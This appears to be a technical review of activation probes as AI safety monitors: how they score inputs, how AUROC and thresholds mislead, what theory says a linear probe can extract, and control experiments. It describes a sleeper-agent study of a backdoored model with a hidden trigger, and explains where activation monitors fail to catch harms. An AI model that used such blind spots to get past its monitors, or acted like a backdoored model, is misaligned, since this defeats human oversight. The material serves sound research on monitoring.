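# Can Activation Probes Detect Harms That a Model Does Not Represent?

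## What a probe is, and what it means for a model not to represent a harm

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal numbers to predict something about the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a request is fraudulent. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. They began to use probes around 2015 to find out what networks had learned. AI companies now also run probes as safety monitors, because a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed and so needs very little extra computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system an activation monitor and contrasts it with a text monitor, a second language model that receives only the first model's input and output text.

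Researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows. Suppose a probe catches most attempts to defraud pensioners. The model may have already computed something like "this is a scam", so that training the probe only located that concept. Or the model may have computed only simpler features, such as an elderly recipient, a bank and an urgent tone, and the probe learned to combine them from its labels. The difference matters most for harms that nobody foresaw. A probe that has found the model's own concept may also detect unfamiliar cases, while one that learned the concept from examples has little basis for classifying cases unlike them.

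### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one long list of numbers per token, often several thousand of them. These lists are the activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its own contribution to the list it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update as

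h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the sum of the two terms before it. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term transforms each token's list separately. Because of attention, the activations at the last word of a request can carry information about the whole request. A single entry seldom means much by itself because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so probes weigh all the entries together.

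McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, followed a fairly typical procedure. They wanted to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write examples of high-stakes messages, such as a complaint about negligence at a construction site, and low-stakes ones, such as a rant about where to have dinner. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each text, and the researchers threw out ambiguous texts and those in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the answer. They ran the rest through Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and recorded the activations at layer 31. Llama is the backbone here, the frozen model whose activations the probe reads.

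The result is a set of pairs (h, y), where h is a list of activations and y is 1 for a high-stakes text and 0 for a low-stakes one. (A text of fifty tokens produces fifty lists, so something has to merge them. Averaging is the simplest option.) A linear probe computes the score

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight from the list w, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias, to get a score s. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b step by step to reduce the loss −y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s)), which is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. Training does not change the backbone's weights.

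For example, a probe trained on activations with three entries might end up with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A new text with h = (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) then scores 3 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. A text with h = (0.3, 0.9, 0.4) scores 0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) finds w more simply, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Other probes are more elaborate. The one that McKenzie and colleagues preferred learns which tokens to weight most heavily. Alfano and colleagues use a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters and a running memory of the conversation, which takes a weighted sum only at the end. The more a probe does before that final sum, the harder it is to tell whether the model or the probe computed the answer.

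To turn a score s into an alarm, someone must pick a threshold τ and flag every text with s > τ. Schwarz set τ so that about 95% of a sample of harmful requests would score above it. Alfano and colleagues instead set τ so that at most 5% of a set of harmless conversations would.

### Measuring a probe

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both rates change with the score threshold for flagging a text, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

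Suppose four harmful texts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The harmful text scores higher in 17 of the 20 harmful–harmless pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. A threshold of 0.5 catches three of the four harmful texts, a true-positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five harmless texts, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive, but the monitor then catches only half the harmful texts.

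A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still perform poorly as an alarm. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six out-of-distribution datasets, meaning datasets from different sources than the training examples, and the mean AUROC was above 0.91. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. If a service received a million requests a day, of which a thousand were harmful, a probe with those rates would raise 430 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones.

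A threshold that works on one dataset can also fail on another. Schwarz built five probes, each for a different model, with AUROCs above 0.99 on a broad test of harmful against harmless requests. On pairs of requests about the same topic, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, and the original thresholds flagged between 69% and 99% of the harmless requests. An AUROC describes a probe's performance on a particular dataset, so a safety claim also needs to specify the threshold and the kind of harmless traffic.

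### From grammar to safety

Belinkov's critical survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that stand for single words. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the same idea to image networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They trained a separate linear probe at each of many depths in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, to predict the category. The probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers.

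That improvement comes from a change in the form of the information. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about the picture than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point by comparing a photograph of a lion with a print-out of the picture's raw computer code. The print-out contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. They also found that a probe can do well on a network that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for reading handwritten digits, probes on the random features cut the error from 8% to 2%.

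Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that they could read many properties from language models' activations, including parts of speech, sentence structure and sentence length. Belinkov asks what such results establish, for example whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data, so without a comparison we can learn little from it about the model alone.

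*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how researchers adapted probes for safety work. Probes had been a diagnostic for what a frozen model's internal states contain, and researchers turned them into active monitors, first for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent and then for misuse. Someone who runs a monitor mainly wants it to catch harm. Whether the concept of that harm came from the model or from the labels used to train the probe becomes a practical question when the monitor encounters a harm that its builders did not label.

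### Three meanings of "represents"

In the weakest sense, "the model represents X" means that X is decodable from the model's activations, so that some probe can predict X on examples it was not trained on. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, calls this representation in the sense of information. In this sense, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

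Under that meaning, a probe cannot detect a harm that the model does not represent, because any harm that a probe can detect in new texts is decodable and therefore represented. The meaning is also too broad to be of much use. Activations are computed from the text, so unless the layers have destroyed the relevant detail, a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the text from them and do all the analysis needed to identify the harm.

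A stronger claim is that X can be decoded by a reader too simple to have worked X out itself. Baker and colleagues describe such information as being in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain must process them much further before a simple reader could identify it. Similarly, an encrypted file contains its original text in a form that only someone with the key can read. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between a property that can be computed from the activations and one that the activations encode.

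*What are They Thinking?* (2026) records the common criticism that a probe may learn the target feature itself instead of detecting it in the model. Researchers usually guard against this by using linear probes, and some also retrain the probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise. Belinkov reports disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Many researchers prefer simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for the most complex one available, on the grounds that it gives the best estimate of the information present. The two camps seem to be measuring different things. A complex probe is suited to testing whether the information can be decoded at all, but not whether the model computed the feature or left that to the probe. Even a linear probe is only relatively simple, since with several thousand weights it can combine a great many features.

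The strongest claim is that X is decodable and the model uses it, so that changing this part of the activations would change the model's behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) credits the philosopher Harding with stating information and use as separate criteria. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts both and adds a third, which Harding also defends, that activations represent X only if they could misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* omits this third criterion, arguing that it explains nothing further. The use criterion matters more for monitors, and the evidence on it is mixed. Belinkov describes one experiment in which researchers improved a model's grammar by using a probe to alter its activations. In another, erasing properties that probes could read well did not necessarily hurt the model's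 performance much.

A monitor can work without meeting the use criterion, because it needs only a reliable sign of harm. Whether it can work without meeting the middle criterion is harder to say. The best case for thinking that models do supply the concept is a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues recount. It used a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger in the input switches on a hidden harmful policy. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector from generic question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one version and no in the other. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so the labels could not have taught the detector what to look for. It still identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues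 suggested that this may be simply because the two kinds of input lay so far apart in the activations that many directions would have separated them. Ordinary harms may be much less conspicuous than a planted backdoor.

### Five ways to miss a harm

When a monitor misses a harm, the only visible result is a score below the threshold. The fault may lie in the input, the model, the probe or the labels. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a property, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

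Sometimes the input lacks the facts that make a request harmful. "Help me reset the password for this account" is routine from the owner but the start of a theft when someone else sends it. Schwarz writes the harm label as H = h(T, I, C), a function of the text T, the intent I and the context C, which includes authorisation. If the owner and the thief type the same words into the same conversation, the model computes the same activations and every probe returns the same score. Better labels cannot help, so an outside check, such as a login, has to supply the missing fact.

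In other cases the facts are in the text, but the model does not compute the concept. For example, the first letters of the lines in a farewell poem for a colleague might spell out an insult. A model that has to correct the poem's punctuation does not need to put those letters together, and may well not do so. If it does not, "this poem contains an insult" is an absent concept, because the model does not compute it even though the input determines whether it is true. A linear probe would then have nothing to find. A larger probe might still learn to put the letters together itself, and would then detect an insult that the model does not represent.

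The model may also represent the parts of a concept without representing the concept itself. Suppose a website bans lottery adverts on its pages for children but allows them on its pages for parents. The activations might contain one feature for lotteries and another for a young audience, but none for "breaks this site's rule". If each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, a probe that gives both a weight of 1 and uses a threshold of 1.5 will flag exactly the banned adverts, even though the combination came from the probe's training labels rather than from the model. But the probe will miss a beer advert on the children's pages, which scores only 1. A probe that had found an existing concept of "unsuitable for children" in the model might catch it. The monitor's coverage, meaning the range of harms it catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms, therefore depends here on whether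 the concept came from the model or from the labels.

An entangled concept does leave a trace in the activations, but it is mixed with the trace of something else. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". The same confusion can hide real danger, since mild wording such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious message. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would make the probe miss more serious messages.

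Lastly, the model may represent a harm but the monitor may miss it because nobody supplied labels for it. For instance, a model could clearly represent flattery when it praises a business plan with an obvious flaw, but a monitor trained only on labelled examples of fraud and weapons may not detect it. Belinkov counts this among the limits inherent in probing, since someone must choose the property before training starts, and McKenzie and colleagues warn of blind spots where developers overlook a relevant concept. One proposed remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. People then inspect these components. *Position* (2025) concedes that such tools may do worse than other methods when the concept is known in advance, but argues that they are good at finding concepts nobody had thought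 to look for.

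## What theory says a simple reader can extract

A probe's success is weaker evidence about a model when the probe could have done more of the work itself. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the score of a probe with unlimited size and training data would reflect the input text, not the model.

### An unlimited reader measures the input

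Their argument uses mutual information, I(X; Y), the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. Suppose half of all requests are harmful. Before anyone reads a request, the uncertainty about its label Y is 1 bit, and if the text X always settles the question, I(X; Y) is 1 bit. A model computes its activations R from the text and nothing else, so by the data processing inequality

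I(R; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

If no two texts produce the same activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from its activations. The inequality applies to that step too, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(R; Y), and the two quantities must be equal.

Pimentel and colleagues treated this uniqueness as a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved it for the usual kind of transformer language model. If the weights start at random values and training proceeds in the ordinary way, the probability that two different prompts give identical activations at their last token is zero. They found no such collision in billions of comparisons on six models, and they wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. (Quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, can break the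 guarantee.)

A model's activations hold as much information about fraud as the text does, even if the model has never computed anything like "this is fraud". For an unlimited probe, finding fraud in the activations is therefore no different from learning to recognise it.

Real probes fall well short of this ideal, as experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show. They trained deep probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either activations from BERT, Google's language model, or fastText word embeddings. BERT's activations depend on the whole sentence and in theory also reveal the word itself, so they cannot hold less information than the word alone. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes extracted slightly less information from BERT than from fastText. The researchers attributed this to limited training data and urged others to define how easily a reader can extract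 a property.

### Two ways to limit the reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit into the definition of information. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains after the reader sees X is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. E averages over examples, and "inf" selects the predictor in V with the lowest average loss. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with a reader who sees nothing (∅):

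I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the data can increase it. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message greatly increases the information about its topic that an ordinary text classifier can use, without increasing the mutual information between the message and its topic. The layers of a language model may do something similar for harm by turning facts scattered through a text into a form that a weighted sum can use.

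V-information still assumes that the reader has found the best predictor in V, which may take many labels. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objected to this assumption and proposed measuring what a learner can extract after a given number of examples. By that measure, extra information can make predictions worse. With very few labels, learners given BERT's long vectors overfitted and did worse than a simple table of frequencies. This matters for monitoring a new kind of harm, for which developers may have only a handful of examples.

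*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the same kind of effort as the length of a message. A sender has the activations and the labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gave a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The total number of bits is the description length, which is short when the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

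For example, suppose the sender transmits 1,600 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in every later block, the remaining 1,500 labels take 0.152 bits each, and the total is 328 bits. If the probability for another harm climbs slowly, from 0.5 in the second block to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in the next three, the total is 635 bits, although the two probes end up equally good.

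Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict either each word's true part of speech or a fixed tag drawn at random for that word. At the first layer above the word embeddings, the probe scored 97.5% on the true tags and 91.9% on the random ones, but the description lengths differed more than fivefold, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the embeddings themselves, accuracy alone would have ranked the two sets of labels in the wrong order, because the probe scored 93.7% on the true tags and 96.3% on the random ones, even though the true tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302.

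### Counting the labellings a linear probe can fit

On a backbone with 4,096 activations per token, even a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight for each activation plus a bias. Requiring the probe to score exactly +1 on each harmful text and −1 on each harmless one, in a set of 4,097 labelled texts, gives 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, provided that no single hyperplane (the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane) contains all the texts' activation vectors.

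A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 extends this to larger sets. There are 2^N ways to label N points with two classes. If the points are in general position in d dimensions, a linear probe with a bias can fit

C(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1 choose 0) + C(N−1 choose 1) + … + C(N−1 choose d)]

of them, where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Up to N = d + 1 this includes every labelling. At N = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 texts in the example, it is exactly half. After that the share collapses, and with 10,000 texts it is below one in 10⁷⁰.

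Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training texts is therefore no evidence that the activations are related to the label, so the probe has to be judged on held-out texts. A probe that had memorised coin-toss labels would score about 50% on 1,000 new texts, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. An accuracy of 80% would rule out memorisation and show that some regularity links the activations to the label, as long as the new texts were not near-copies of the training texts. It would not show whether the backbone had computed the label itself or only features that the probe combines into the label.

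### Two features and two kinds of harm

By Cover's formula, a linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible binary labellings of four points in a plane, provided no three lie on a line. If the points are the corners of a square, the probe cannot fit the two labellings in which each corner shares its label only with the diagonally opposite corner.

Suppose a backbone represents two binary features, A and B, and nothing else. Each has its own activation, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and all four combinations are equally common. Harm might require both features, as with the lottery adverts that a website bans only from its children's pages. Or it might require exactly one. Suppose A means that an invoice asks for payment into a foreign account, and B means that the supplier is foreign. It is normal for the supplier and account to be both foreign or both domestic, but a mismatch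 suggests fraud.

| A | B | Harm if "A and B" | Score A + B − 1.5 | Harm if "exactly one" | Score A + B − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | −1.5 | no | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | no | −0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | no | −0.5 | yes | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | no | 1.5 |

When the harm is "A and B", the score A + B − 1.5 separates harmful from harmless examples, as it did for the lottery adverts. It reaches 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.0 on both old and new examples, even though the backbone has no feature for the harm.

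For "exactly one", no choice of weights classifies all four cases correctly. Suppose the probe computes the score uA + vB + b and predicts harm when the score is above zero. To be right in all four cases, it needs b < 0, u + b > 0, v + b > 0 and u + v + b < 0. Adding the second and third conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0, so u + v + b > −b. Since b is negative, −b is positive, so u + v + b must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. The probe can get three cases right, as the final column shows, so its best accuracy is 75%.

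If a case is harmful when exactly one of two features, A and B, is present, a linear probe on those features has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its weights. Call the weight on A u and the weight on B v. Leaving out the bias, which does not affect ranking, the harmful cases score u and v, and the harmless ones score 0 and u + v. The case with A alone outranks the case with neither if u is positive, and the case with B alone outranks the case with both if u is negative. So one of these comparisons succeeds and the other fails, or both are ties. The same holds for v in the other two comparisons, so the harmful cases win exactly half of the four comparisons, counting a tie as half a win.

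The activations contain 1 bit of information about "exactly one", but a linear probe can extract none of it, so the V-information defined by Xu and colleagues is zero for linear probes. For "A and B", the label has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and a linear probe can remove all of it. V-information would be just as high if the backbone had computed "A and B" itself, so it cannot distinguish a concept that the probe found in the activations from one that the probe built from A and B. Description length is little better at this, because a learner needs few examples to fit two weights and a bias.

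A probe with a hidden layer of two units could detect the mismatch, so the linear probe fails because of its own limits, not because the activations lack the information.

The failure also depends on the four combinations being equally common. If the case with both features made up only 1% of the data and the other three 33% each, the score A + B − 0.5 would reach 99% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.97. It would do about as well on held-out data from the same source. The probe would still flag every legitimate foreign supplier with a foreign account, but this fault would become noticeable only when such suppliers became common.

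### What random features add

Real activations are less tidy than a list of two features. Each layer applies nonlinear functions to mixtures of features, and this can supply the step that a linear probe lacks, even if nobody has trained the layer. Add to A and B a third activation,

r = max(0, A + B − 1)

which is 1 only when both features are present. The sum A + B − 2r is then 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe can detect the mismatch perfectly.

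The third activation can also be random. Let r = max(0, pA + qB + c), with p, q and c drawn at random. Unless r is a plain weighted sum of A and B on all four cases, those cases become four points in general position in three dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can then fit all 16 labellings. Some machine learning methods rely on this by leaving a wide hidden layer at its random weights and training only the linear readout. Belinkov notes that probes on untrained language models also decode a good deal.

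A linear probe can read arbitrary combinations of features only if the layer is wide enough. With 20 binary features there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a linear probe that could fit every labelling of them would need at least 1,048,575 activations. Restricting the harm to pairs of features lowers the requirement, but it can still be large. A score that can depend in any way on 90 binary features and on all their pairs has 90 + 4,005 = 4,095 adjustable terms besides its constant. Reproducing every such score takes at least 4,095 activations, which is about the full width of the example model. The number is higher for random units, because they also mix features in threes and fours.

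A readout that has to discover which of several thousand random mixtures matter also needs labeled examples in proportion to the number of mixtures, unless the pattern is unusually simple. An insult spelled out by the first letters of a poem's lines is a hard case. If the poem has six lines, there are about 309 million possible strings of letters, and a random layer would contain only a faint trace of any one of them. A linear probe may therefore detect some harms that the backbone does not itself compute, but it will almost certainly miss one this intricate.

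A linear probe can thus compose a concept that the backbone lacks when the activations contain the ingredients and the harm roughly follows from adding them up. Many practical harm categories may be of this kind, since warning signs often accumulate. When the harm depends on a mismatch or some other nonlinear combination, the activations must already contain a suitable nonlinear feature, whether from training or by chance. If an ingredient is missing in usable form, no setting of the probe's weights can replace it. The most informative success for a linear probe would therefore be detecting a mismatch, such as "exactly one of A and B", with all the combinations balanced and only a few training labels. The probe would then be relying on computation that the backbone had done.

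### When features outnumber dimensions

So far, each feature has had its own activation. Language models probably need far more features than they have activations, and they seem to fit them in by having features share activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this superposition. In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can give each feature one of these directions, with some overlap between features.

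Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap between features causes little error when they seldom occur together.

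Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activations as a sum of feature directions a_j, each multiplied by the strength z_j of its feature. A linear probe with direction b_i, meant to read feature i, then measures

ẑ_i = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j)

The second term is interference from other features. In the pentagon, for example, each feature's direction is 72° from its two neighbours (an overlap of 0.31) and 144° from the other two (an overlap of −0.81). Suppose a probe reads along the direction of feature 1 and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5. If feature 1 is absent but both its neighbours are present, the score is 0.62 and the probe raises a false alarm. If feature 1 is present together with one of the two features 144° away, the score is 0.19 and the probe misses it.

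A trained probe does not have to point in the same direction as the feature it detects. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy" features whose directions overlap. A "cat" probe can still read its feature perfectly if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction. Training on labels can therefore produce a probe that ignores the features that most often interfere with it. But the probe cannot ignore all other features when features outnumber dimensions, and training does not push it to ignore a feature that is absent from the training data.

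Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that for linear probes to read every feature accurately in every combination, a layer's width must be at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Nonlinear methods that search for a small set of features to explain the activations need a width of only about k × log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear probe does not greatly change the width it needs.

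Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how many dimensions are needed to read a million features with 100 active at once. Nonlinear methods would need about 920 and linear probes about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. These figures describe the worst case and assume that unknown constants in the formulas equal 1, so they allow only a rough comparison. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, replied that if the feature directions are random, a width proportional to k × log m is enough to read a typical input with high probability, where k is the number of active features and m is the total number of features.

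For a monitor, the typical case matters more, but rare harms remain difficult. Suppose 100 other features are active at full strength, in random directions, in a layer of width 4,096. The interference on one probe then has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, a normal approximation gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.07%. If one request in 1,000 contains the harm, there will be roughly 0.7 false alarms for every real case. If one in 100,000 does, there will be about 70, because the false-alarm rate stays the same while real cases become rarer.

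Rare features may also get worse directions to begin with. In the toy model that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, common and important features tend to get cleaner directions, because they would cause the most interference or the most serious errors. Rare or unimportant features can overlap with less effect on performance. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks with weak superposition leave out the rarer features, while networks with strong superposition represent every feature but with overlap. "Important" here means useful for the network's training task. For a language model, that task is mostly predicting text, so a harm can matter greatly to society and still get a poor direction or none.

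Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how probes handle new combinations of features, using artificial data whose true features were known. The label depended on a single feature. In one illustration, that feature appeared in training only alongside a second one, and the test examples paired it with a third. Linear probes that had fitted the training combinations well often failed on the new one. In larger experiments with up to 500 features, a nonlinear method that learned the feature directions from the data reached 0.92 accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, against 0.83 for linear probes. A nonlinear method given the true directions reached about 0.97, so the data did contain the information needed to predict the label.

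The gap nearly vanished on a real language model. With activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear method averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification datasets, and linear probes averaged 95.6%. But the test examples came from the same sources as the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat the harder test on natural text because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts.

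## Experiments that change the labels, the weights or the activations

A linear probe can score perfectly on a harm that the backbone never computed, so accuracy alone does not show where the concept came from. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks for probes that detect harmful content in the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) It concludes from these scores that safety-relevant information "already lives" in the activations in a linearly separable form. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as a linear probe on the same activations, and could have scored about as well by learning much of the concept "harmful" from their labels.

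To separate these explanations, experimenters change only one part of the set-up. They train the probe on meaningless labels, replace the backbone's weights with random numbers, or delete part of the activations to see whether the model behaves differently.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe could learn without help from the model. They trained probes to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and compared this with a control task, in which probes predict random tags of the kind Voita and Titov later used, one for each distinct word. No language model could have learned these random tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

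On activations from the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so the extra capacity improved accuracy almost entirely on the random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

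Linear probes are not always the best choice, though. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control version, each distinct word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Their simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task but 93.0% on the control. The simplest probes may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, but a larger probe that scores higher could equally well be learning the task itself as extracting that information.

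The larger tagging probe's errors suggest how this happens. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", it tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself.

Low selectivity is therefore a warning that a probe could have memorised its vocabulary. High selectivity is only limited evidence that the model represents the harm, because a control task only tests for memorisation. The linear probe for lottery adverts on children's pages got its rule from its training labels, but it would still count as highly selective because it would do badly on thousands of random word labels.

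The control score itself also has a problem. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) pointed out that if control accuracy measured only the probe's capacity, it should stay the same whatever model the probe reads. They trained two probes on both GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a copy with random weights. They also tried a method without a separate classifier, in which 200 artificial tokens are placed before the text and tuned to make the frozen model itself output the right tag.

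| Reader | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Tuned artificial tokens | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

All three readers had lower control accuracy on the untrained model than on the trained one. A reader must recognise a word to give it its random tag, and words were evidently easier to recognise in the trained GPT-2. The artificial tokens had the lowest selectivity in the table, a gap of 19.8 points on the trained model. But on the untrained model, their accuracy on the real tags was barely higher than that of always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), so they seem to have learned very little by themselves.

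Selectivity is still useful for choosing between similar probes on the same backbone, but it is a poor basis for comparing backbones, or even layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there has to rely more on information that ELMo computed from context.

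### Random weights

An untrained-model baseline is more direct. Researchers train the same probe on a model with the backbone's architecture but random weights. If the probe can still decode a property, the backbone did not need training to make that property decodable.

A probe can sometimes read simple properties almost as accurately from untrained layers as from trained ones. Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, and a linear probe on them tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. A word's part of speech mostly follows from the word itself, and random layers do not destroy that information. The untrained layers fell further behind when the probe had to find which word each word depends on grammatically, with 79.9% accuracy against 84.5% for the second layer and 89.7% for the first. Li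 and colleagues randomised the embeddings too, and the accuracy of a linear tagging probe dropped from 89.6% to 38.8%. An untrained baseline can therefore be strong or weak, depending on which weights the researchers reset. For a harm that a probe could identify from a few words, a baseline that keeps the trained embeddings would be the more demanding test.

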